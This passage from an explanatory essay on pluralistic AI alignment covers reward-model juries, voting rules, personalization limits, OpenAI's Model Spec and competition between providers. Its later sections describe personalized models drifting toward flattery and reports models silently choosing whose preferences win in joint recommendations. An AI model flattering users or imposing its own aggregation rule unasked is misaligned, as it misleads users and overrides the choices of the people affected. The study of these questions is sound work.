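In the three-answer example, RLHF and Nash learning both choose A, which has an average value of 2.4, although C averages 2.8, only 1.17 times as much. If the small group valued C at 100 instead of 10, the votes would be the same and both methods would still choose A, but the ratio would be 8.7. People in this example always make the same choice between the same two answers, so the guarantee does not limit the loss.

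### Who bears the loss

Distortion describes the average over everybody, and Gölz and colleagues say themselves that a high average is necessary but not sufficient. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, examined what happens to groups within the population. They used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and turned each person's ratings into a single simulated comparison for training. They then calculated how far each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, fell short of the best fixed policy for that group. They repeated the test with answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which a language model had rated while playing different people. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group:

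| Ratings | No training, all options equally likely | Nash learning | Policy that knows each user's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, rated by people | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Answers, rated by a language model | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.07 |

With the coffees, Nash learning raised average welfare but left the worst-served group further from its best outcome than serving a coffee at random did. The second dataset gave a different result, partly because two of its six answers were factually wrong, which made choosing at random bad for nearly everyone. The researchers deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, so these figures probably overstate the gap for a typical group.

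The policy in the last column comes from a method that extends the Nash guarantee to every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. The method learns a lottery for each group and serves each user a mixture of their groups' lotteries. When almost everyone in a group shares a favorite, and the drift limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The method requires the developer to list the groups in advance and the system to know which ones a user belongs to. It can't help when everyone has to receive the same answer.

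## One decision for a group: juries of reward models and who picks the rule

With averages and lotteries, developers build the aggregation rule into a policy during training. They can instead leave the policy unchanged and hold a vote each time it answers, but someone must then specify the voters and the rule. A language model can also pick the rule itself when users ask it to choose for a group, and a recent experiment tested when models do this.

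### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that can follow a society's values as they change, without repeating expensive training. It has three stages:

1. Learn a few shared reward components from a large set of comparisons, as LoRe does, and fit a short list of weights for each annotator.
2. Have the policy propose several answers to a prompt. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the answer that the user sees.
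3. At intervals, ask new annotators a few questions, fit their weights while keeping the components fixed, and add them to the pool of jurors.

Fitting a new juror's weights works much as it does in LoRe, but adds a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a juror whose few choices are perfectly consistent would have no best fit, because larger weights would always fit those choices slightly better.

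Jurors submit rankings, not scores, so multiplying all of one juror's weights by 10 doesn't change that juror's ballot. Rankings don't need the common unit and zero point that the max-min objective requires, but they also don't show how much anyone has at stake. In the three-answer example, 24 members of a 30-person jury that mirrors the population rank A first. A then wins under all four voting rules that Freedman tests, no matter how much the other six jurors value C.

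Two of those rules, Borda and Copeland, have come up already. Plurality counts only first places. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, passes each of its votes to that juror's next choice, and repeats until one answer is left.

Instant runoff handles near-identical answers well, and language models often produce them. Suppose 18 jurors want a "yes" and 12 want a "no", but the "yes" jurors split 10 to 8 between two wordings. Plurality selects "no" with 12 votes. Instant runoff drops the less popular "yes" and transfers its 8 votes to the other wording, which wins 18 to 12.

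It can also eliminate a good compromise. Suppose 12 jurors rank three answers X, Y, Z, another 11 rank them Z, Y, X, and 7 put Y at the top. The rule eliminates Y first, even though Y would beat X by 18 to 12 and Z by 19 to 11 in head-to-head votes.

### Jurors from three centuries

Nobody has data on future values, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past, without using any real person's preferences. The six reward components are moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set these components by hand instead of learning them, so the test skips most of the first stage. Freedman also wrote typical weights for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with two factions in each. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two fresh copies of it rated them on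 the six concerns.

Each simulated juror made 20 comparisons on subjects such as blasphemy and divorce. The fitted rewards then put 86% to 91% of pairs of new answers in the same order as the juror's true rewards. Juries of 30 voted on ten answers to each of three questions, and Freedman drew every jury 200 times. The mixed jury had ten members from each century. The table describes the most frequent winners:

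| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, God set men over women | Give the vote, in lawful steps, to women who earned it in the war | Yes, without conditions | 16th-century answer under plurality and instant runoff, 20th-century answer under Borda and Copeland |
| Should marriage be a lifelong union of man and woman, headed by the husband? | Yes, he governs like a king | Yes, if he provides, he has earned the final word | No, in one of two versions | 16th-century answer under plurality and instant runoff, 20th-century answer under Borda and Copeland |
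| Should the state try and punish accused witches? | Yes | Yes | No, in one of two versions | Yes |

With the mixed jury, whoever picks the voting rule largely decides whether the system tells users that women should have a vote. The result also depends on which jurors are drawn. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the draws, so a different 30 people from the same three centuries would often have chosen another answer.

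Freedman suggests that the rule may matter more when jurors are diverse, but the details of the results fit this explanation poorly. All four rules agreed in seven of nine cases for juries from a single century and in only one of three for the mixed jury. But the 20th-century jurors' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08 or 0.09, nearly as low as in the mixed jury, and the rules still agreed on every question. Both disagreements among the single-century juries came from the 21st century, where the correlations were 0.40 and 0.49. The rule probably matters most when one answer is a large faction's favorite and another is acceptable to nearly everyone, which an average correlation doesn't measure.

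Freedman acknowledges that the winners in single-century juries largely follow from the handwritten weights. The simulation also leaves out factual beliefs. Its 20th-century jury favors state punishment of witches because the jurors have moral priorities but no beliefs about whether witchcraft is real. A change in factual belief can alter people's judgments even if their values stay the same, and six moral weights represent that change poorly.

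### Keeping the jury up to date

For regular use, Freedman proposes a sliding window. In every period, the developer recruits $N$ new annotators and drops jurors who joined $\omega$ or more periods ago. Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the current population's:

$$\text{distance}\;\le\;\text{estimation error}+\text{sampling error}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Estimation error comes from fitting jurors' weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from chance in who was recruited. The last term accounts for out-of-date jurors, where $\delta$ is the most the population can shift in one period. In a window of five periods, jurors are two periods out of date on average, so this term is $2\delta$.

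A longer window keeps more jurors, but their views are older. Extra jurors also reduce the sampling error slowly. With six components, the rate Freedman expects implies that halving the error could take about 32 times as many jurors.

The distance covers only values that the fixed components can express. If people start to care about something new, the jury can miss the change and still look up to date by this measure. A jury close to the population can also pick a different winner than the population would, since a small difference can flip a close vote.

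### Choosing who sits on the jury

Freedman draws jurors at random and leaves better selection to future work. Selection is the main subject of *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which developed the jury idea for a simpler task, judging whether online comments are toxic. Classifiers for this task usually learn from the majority's label. In *Jury Learning*, the developer instead fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in them, for example by race, gender or political affiliation.

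Their model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a comment. It then draws 100 juries that match the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and uses the median of these averages as the verdict. The software can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much a decision depends on the developer's choice of jurors.

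The dataset had 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators on a scale from 0 to 4. The new model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version that knew annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so people within a group differ considerably. The standard classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the new model.

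Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the juries. White people made up 74% of the jury implied by the original data. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as large a share of non-White members as that jury, and they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual. The comparison didn't include a jury with the dataset's original makeup, so some of those changes may come from the more accurate model rather than the new jurors.

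An openly chosen jury can still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could exclude a relevant group or seat racist jurors, and that a platform could use its jury to escape blame for its own policies. They recommend publishing the jury's makeup so that the people affected can challenge it. One developer can pick the jury, whereas in American courts the two sides argue over who will serve. The simulated jurors also never talk to each other, while court jurors deliberate.

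Jury seats don't protect a minority if the voting rule always lets the majority win. Suppose the college-admissions company gives two of 12 seats to low-income students. If the other ten jurors would rather not read about the Pell Grant, the students lose 10 to 2. Gordon and colleagues allow the jury to change with the subject, so the company could give low-income students seven seats whenever a question concerns money, but it would have to decide which questions qualify.

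### Whether a predicted vote is a vote

A jury can pick the wrong winner even if its models predict people well. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies which voting rules tolerate prediction errors. Suppose 55% of people rank X first and Y second, while 45% rank Y first and X last among many options. X would win a real vote between the two. Models are more likely to confuse options that a person ranks close together, so suppose they swap X and Y for one in ten of X's supporters and for nobody else. X's predicted support falls to 49.5%, and Y wins.

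Kahng and colleagues prove that Copeland and other rules that follow pairwise majorities can fail in this way even when the true margins are large. Borda is very unlikely to swap two options if there are many voters and the options' average scores are far enough apart. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) similarly reports that majority voting can be much more vulnerable to errors by AI systems that vote for absent people than fairer methods are.

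Reliability is a good reason to use Borda, but it has nothing to do with which compromise is fairest. In Freedman's mixed jury, a developer who chose Borda for that reason would also be choosing a different answer about women's rights from the one instant runoff usually gives.

Prediction errors can also affect some groups more than others. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) distinguishes matching each person's vote from matching the overall result, and warns that predicted votes can misrepresent a demographic group even when overall accuracy looks acceptable. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so the overall result can be right even when many individual votes are predicted wrongly.

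Better predictions would not resolve the question of consent. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives for public deliberation, cites a definition of "digital representation" that requires an agent to reach the same collective outcome as the person it represents would have. An accurate model could meet this standard for someone who has never heard of the vote. But an annotator who agreed to rate comments has not, by doing so, agreed to decide other people's cases, and cannot hear new arguments, change a vote or resign. *Habermolt* goes further than the definition by having people write their own input and letting them inspect and correct what an agent said for them.

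*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gave people more control over the models that voted on their behalf. The study was done with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organizations that need it. Twenty percent of those organizations were receiving 70% of the donations, partly because staff often decided by convenience. Donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and staff each trained a model by comparing possible deliveries, and could also write scoring rules. They saw examples of each model's decisions and chose the model that represented them better. For each donation, the chosen models ranked the recipients, and Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation for staff. In tests on past donations, the recommendations spread food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

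According to Kahng and colleagues, the participants also decided how much weight each type of stakeholder should have. These models are a much more legitimate way to represent people than models of annotators who don't know about the vote. Even so, the researchers chose the Borda voting rule, and the people who would eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent these people, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white.

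The organization that runs a system can therefore shape the result without casting a vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats stakeholders as voters and excludes the company that controls the AI system, but someone still has to set up the election. Freedman warns that if developers choose the jury, the questions and the rule without transparency or public input, unrepresentative results could appear democratically legitimate.

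### When a model chooses for two people

People can also ask a language model to decide for a group without mentioning a rule at all. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what happens when two people want a joint recommendation from five options. The test compares two rules: pick the option with the highest total rating, or pick the one whose lower rating is highest. In one of Du's cases, the ratings were:

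| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| "Other" | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Choosing the highest total selects C, and choosing the highest minimum selects D. Du compared the two rules on 2,000 sets of ratings. Half were randomly generated, and half came from pairs of people who had rated the same five films on the website MovieLens. The rules selected different options in 1,200 sets. In another 400, both people had the same favorite. In the remaining 400, the two people had different favorites, but both rules selected the same option.

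Du gave every set to three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model responded to every set under three conditions, for 18,000 responses in all. In one condition, the prompt contained only a request for a recommendation. In another, the user kept the choice of rule and told the model to ask before recommending anything if reasonable methods led to different options. In the third, the user told the model to choose a reasonable method itself.

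When the rules conflicted, the models committed to a single option this often:

| Who chooses the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| User | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows mostly show that the models follow clear instructions. The top row is more informative because it shows that the models nearly always settle the conflict themselves unless told otherwise. When the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which method led to which option and asked which to use, so they can recognize the conflict.

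Keeping the choice didn't stop the models from making easy recommendations. When both people had the same favorite, GPT recommended an option 100% of the time, Claude 98.5% and Qwen 82.8%. When the people had different favorites but the two rules picked the same option, the rates were 1.0%, 65.3% and 20.3%. GPT's caution is defensible, because other reasonable methods, such as taking turns choosing, could lead to a different option.

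When the models did choose, they favored different people. For cases where the rules conflicted, the table gives the share of recommendations that matched the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the highest minimum.

| Model | Random ratings, not specified | Random ratings, model chooses | Film ratings, not specified | Film ratings, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
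| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Given film ratings and no rule to follow, GPT and Qwen usually picked the option with the highest total, while Claude usually protected the less satisfied person. When Du named the rule, the models found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so lack of ability doesn't explain the differences. The models also don't seem to have a fixed rule of their own, since repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. Two people who let a model choose therefore can't predict which rule it will use from its name or even its previous answer.

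Du notes that the test covers only two people, two rules and a single exchange, with explicit ratings. With two people, no majority can outvote a minority, so the test doesn't show how a model would treat the 20% in the three-answer example. The test also assumes that both people use the rating scale the same way. As with the max-min objective, shifting all of one person's ratings can change which option has the highest minimum.

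Another limit is that the model was talking to only one of the two people, as the labels "You" and "Other" suggest. If it asks that person which rule to use, they can see that D gives them 4 and C gives them 1 and choose the rule that selects D, while the other person, who rated C at 9, has no say.

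## Separate answers for separate users: common limits and effects on others

Two people who use a chatbot separately can often each get their favorite answer, which isn't always possible when they need a joint recommendation. Variational preference learning, PAL and LoRe take advantage of this by fitting a reward to each user. If each person's welfare depends only on the answer that person receives, a developer who serves everyone separately never has to trade one person's welfare against another's.

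### Why separate answers can avoid the choice

Suppose user $i$ receives answer $y_i$ and gets welfare $u_i(y_i)$ from it. Let $W(u_1,\dots,u_n)$ be any aggregation rule that never falls when one person gains and nobody loses. Let $y_i^{*}$ be the answer that is best for user $i$. Then $u_i(y_i)\le u_i(y_i^{*})$ for every user, so switching users to their best answers one at a time never lowers $W$:

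$$W\big(u_1(y_1),u_2(y_2),\dots\big)\le W\big(u_1(y_1^{*}),u_2(y_2),\dots\big)\le\dots\le W\big(u_1(y_1^{*}),\dots,u_n(y_n^{*})\big)$$

The average and the max-min rule both meet the condition, so they lead to the same choice. In the three-answer example, giving each group its favorite (A or C) produces both the highest possible average (4.4) and the highest possible minimum (3).

Giving each user a separate answer also removes the need to compare rewards across people. The units and constants that complicated averages and the max-min rule don't affect which answer a user likes best, so ordinary comparisons are enough to identify it. The developer doesn't have to decide how much a small group should count, because its weight wouldn't change anyone's answer.

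The proof does not cover a few rules. For example, a rule might subtract 0.3 times the gap between the two groups from the average. Serving A and C then scores 4.4 − 2.1 = 2.3, while serving A and B scores 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5, so the rule would withhold C from the small group, which is hard to defend when doing so helps nobody.

The proof relies more heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the fitted reward measures what is good for the user. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, decline to assume this, especially when a system infers preferences from behavior. The second is that each answer affects only the user who receives it.

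### When one user's answer affects someone else

Now suppose that each member of the majority loses 1.5 whenever the system gives the minority C. The best answer for the majority to receive is still A, so the only question is what the minority should get:

| Majority gets | Minority gets | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
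| A | B | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| A | A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

Maximizing the average means giving the minority C, while the max-min rule means giving it B. The developer again has to choose between people, even though everyone gets a separate answer.

A system built on personal rewards would give the minority C without accounting for the loss to others, because annotators compare answers as if they would receive them, and their choices contain no information about losses from answers that other people receive. If the loss were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the average would also favor B, but the system would still serve C. Separate answers can even make everyone worse off. If each group gains 1 from its favorite answer and loses 2 when the other group gets its favorite, serving both favorites leaves each person with a net loss of 1.

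Some answers affect other people because the user passes them on. Kirk and colleagues give the example of someone who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments and posts them online. A fraudster could similarly value a message because it deceives its reader. Other answers affect people through the user's decisions, as when a doctor asks which drug to prescribe or a citizen asks how to vote.

Competition for something scarce has the same effect. If the college-admissions chatbot tells one student about a scholarship with ten places, another student's chance of getting it may fall. Other effects matter only when they add up across many users. One person who hears only political views they agree with has little effect on anyone else, but Kirk and colleagues worry that many such people could divide a society and affect its elections. Each user's contribution is too small to show up in any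 personal reward.

Besides measuring a loss, someone has to decide whether it counts. The 1.5 could be an injury or irritation at the thought of other people receiving C. Kirk and colleagues point out that John Stuart Mill's harm principle would allow personalization as long as it harms nobody else, while Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might ask whether it serves the common good. A developer who counts disapproval as a loss gives majorities a say over what minorities may read, but ignoring disapproval may mean missing real damage that people describe only in those terms.

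To weigh effects on other people, a developer needs to know what the population as a whole thinks, which personal rewards aren't designed to show. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly distinguish personalization from pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make models reflect people's differing preferences. They treat the two as related but separate because predicting individuals well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

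### Personalization within bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose letting users adapt a model within limits that apply to everyone. Their case for adaptation begins with who shapes a model's default behavior. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, cites one project in which five contractors supplied half of the feedback data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. Users of a single shared model therefore get behavior shaped by the preferences of a few strangers, who were following a developer's instructions.

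A personalized model could explain a subject at a student's level, take account of a patient's medical history, or give legal information for the right country. It could serve people whose dialects or disabilities a default model handles badly. It could also drop assumptions that suit only some users. For example, when researchers asked WebGPT, an early question-answering system, what a wedding looks like, it described mostly Western customs.

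Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. A model that is useful because it knows a lot about its user holds data that others could steal or exploit, and one that seems to understand people may encourage dependence or unhealthy attachment. Guessing someone's values from their nationality or from similar users amounts to profiling. The people for whom the defaults work worst also have to do the most correcting. Kirk and colleagues don't estimate how likely or severe any of these risks are.

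They propose three tiers of control, in which no lower tier can override a higher one:

1. National laws and international rights frameworks forbid some outputs to everyone, such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide.
2. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits. One might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only centrist positions.
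3. Users control whatever is left, such as reading level, style and what the system remembers about them.

The middle tier covers most of the disputed cases. Suppose C is legal in the modified example. A company that allows it produces the same outcome as averaging, and a company that forbids it produces the same outcome as the max-min rule. The limit is thus an aggregate decision about C, although each user still has a personal reward. Kirk and colleagues expect companies to base such limits on ethics, community norms, strategy or profit. People who use another company's product, or none, can bear the losses without influencing the limit.

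Even a limit that sounds uncontroversial, such as a ban on toxic language, depends on whose judgement defines it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, though this figure overstates the conflict because "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different ratings. There was also a systematic difference by gender, with men rating the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

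Ali and colleagues then trained models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing each answer's ratings with the majority's view. A language model scored the results, so the comparison depends on that model's standard of toxicity. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. The experiment still shows that a developer can change the practical effect of a common limit by combining the same ratings differently. As with pruning a calibrated ensemble, a limit based on the majority's view can exclude harmless minority tastes along with dangerous ones.

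### What OpenAI lets users change

OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the rules by how easily users can change them:

| Kind of rule | Examples | How a user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Not at all |
| Firm default | Truthfulness, objectivity | Only with an explicit instruction |
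| Flexible default | Tone, style | With an instruction, or implicitly through the conversation |

Hard rules also apply to the outside developers who build products on OpenAI's models, and users under 18 have further safeguards. Most other behavior is a default. For example, a user's request to be insulted for fun normally overrides a default against abuse.

The document also settles some questions about third parties. In one example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company when a user asks, without first demanding an ethical justification. The people who might be harmed by the company's products have no part in that conversation. OpenAI explains that it doesn't want to judge the morality of every request, so it restricts users' freedom only where it considers a rule necessary for everyone. This position is reasonable, but it favors the user whenever no hard rule covers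 the harm to others.

OpenAI's staff write the rules. The company says that any employee can propose a change, that dozens have contributed text, and that people from several departments approve the final version. It also considers public feedback. This process is much more open than embedding the choice in a loss function, because outsiders can read the rules and object to them, though they can't vote on them.

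OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. In a change that could affect third parties, users can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which used to be a hard rule. Mowshowitz regrets this change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Hard rules against serious harm still apply.

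Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

### Flattery and narrowed views

OpenAI says that truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift" as a model adapts to someone. A personalized reward model can easily cause this drift, because a user's choice between two answers doesn't show whether they picked one for being correct or for being flattering.

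Policy training can then turn a user's mild preference for agreement into near-constant agreement. Suppose a user picks the more agreeable of two answers 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a reward gap of 0.85. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\tau$ is 0.2, the trained policy gives the agreeable one 98.6% of the time. The user preferred the other answer 30% of the time but almost never sees it, and therefore has few chances to correct the system.

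Kirk and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop in recommender systems, where people can rate only what the system has shown them, so the range of what they see can shrink. In the 2023 version they add that people may also become more like one another, since a system with little data about one user uses data from similar users. PAL and LoRe use other users' data in this way by design, and both start new users on shared defaults.

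Kirk and colleagues draw mostly on evidence from social media, recommender systems and language models that weren't personalized. They report, for example, that ordinary models already tend to repeat the opinions in a user's prompt. That makes flattery a plausible danger, but it doesn't measure how much a personal reward adds to it. The evidence also doesn't show that personalization must narrow the views a user sees, since a user can ask for opposing views, and a system that learned this preference would supply them.

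OpenAI's rules are designed to limit the danger. A user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, which keeps the change visible. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October update also explains how the model should use memories and past conversations to infer what a user wants. Mowshowitz quotes passages that warn against optimizing for immediate approval. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their regret as their decision.

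These are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document and that training can teach behavior that contradicts it.

### Competition between providers

A company may also have reasons of its own to steer users, such as selling a product. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask whether competition can protect users when no company's interests fully match theirs. In their model, several providers care which actions users take, and each decides in advance how its AI system will converse. Each user then picks the most useful provider, talks to its system and takes an action.

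The main result requires a condition called Weak Market Alignment. In its exact form, it has two parts. Each provider's utility must be a sum of separate terms, one for each user:

$$u_j^{P}=\sum_i \lambda_{ji}\,F_{ji}(a_i,s)+c_j$$

Here $a_i$ is user $i$'s action, $s$ is the state of the world, and $\lambda_{ji}\ge 0$ is the weight that provider $j$ puts on user $i$. Each user's own utility must then be a weighted sum of the providers' terms for that user, with no negative weights:

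$$u_i=\sum_j w_{ji}\,F_{ji}(a_i,s)+c_i$$

For example, suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs, and each drug's maker offers an AI adviser. The doctor cares about $b$, the benefit to the patient. Each company values $b$, plus 1 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Since the doctor prescribes exactly one of the drugs, the two companies' values add up to $2b+1$. Their opposing biases add only a constant, so averaging the two values and subtracting $1/2$ gives $b$.

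If providers can treat each user differently, the condition guarantees every user, in every equilibrium, at least as good a result as they would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know in common. If one user did worse than this benchmark, any provider could offer that user the benchmark service, leave everyone else's service unchanged, and attract the user. In equilibrium no provider gains from this change, so none of the terms $F_{ji}$ for that user can be higher on average after it. The user's utility is a sum of those terms with non-negative weights, so it can't be higher either. This contradicts the assumption that the user was doing worse than the benchmark.

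Without personalization, the same condition isn't enough. In one of their examples, with numbers we have added, provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 makes the right decision and 0.75 if user 2 gives up and takes a safe option worth very little. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If both users share one public system, a provider that shares what it knows informs both of them and gets 0.25, while one that reveals nothing gets 0.75. So there is an equilibrium in which both providers reveal nothing and neither user learns anything. With separate systems, provider 1 can inform only user 1, and provider 2 can inform only user 2.

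Collina and colleagues do find conditions that protect users of a single public system. Each provider's utility must be a non-negative weighted sum of users' utilities, and the provider must meet a further condition, such as being able to reveal everything it knows. One new user with different preferences can remove this protection for everyone else, but with personalization the existing users keep it.

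The conditions for the personalized result are still demanding. Competition can't remove a bias that all the providers share. If both drug companies profited from the same drug, no weighted sum of their interests would give the patient's benefit alone. Flattery could be such a bias if users stayed longer when the AI agreed with them and every company earned more as a result.

The condition can hold approximately, but the guarantee then weakens by up to

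$$2\varepsilon_U+2\varepsilon_P\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}}{\lambda_{ji}}$$

where $\varepsilon_U$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the largest errors in the formulas for users and providers. The sum only includes providers with a positive weight $w_{ji}$. Small values of $\lambda_{ji}$ make the second term large, so unless $\varepsilon_P$ is zero, the guarantee is weakest for people whom the providers hardly care about.

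Users also have to know how useful each provider would be to them and act sensibly on what they learn. Rivals have to be able to match the personal service, which may be hard if one company has years of a user's conversations. The benchmark doesn't include information that only one company has.

To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues used opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. They tried to reproduce each group's answers with a weighted mix of the models' answers. The mix came closer than the best single model or a simple average, and adding models improved it. Very conservative respondents were the hardest political group to match. This shows that language models differ in useful ways, but a model's survey answers are not the same as its owner's commercial interests. The test also measured average errors rather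 than the largest errors, which the theorem depends on.

The theorem also assumes that each user's welfare depends only on that user's own action, so it doesn't cover losses to third parties. In the modified three-answer example, competition would push providers toward giving the minority C, however much that harmed the majority. A company that refused to provide C could lose those users to a rival, unless a law prohibited both companies from providing it.
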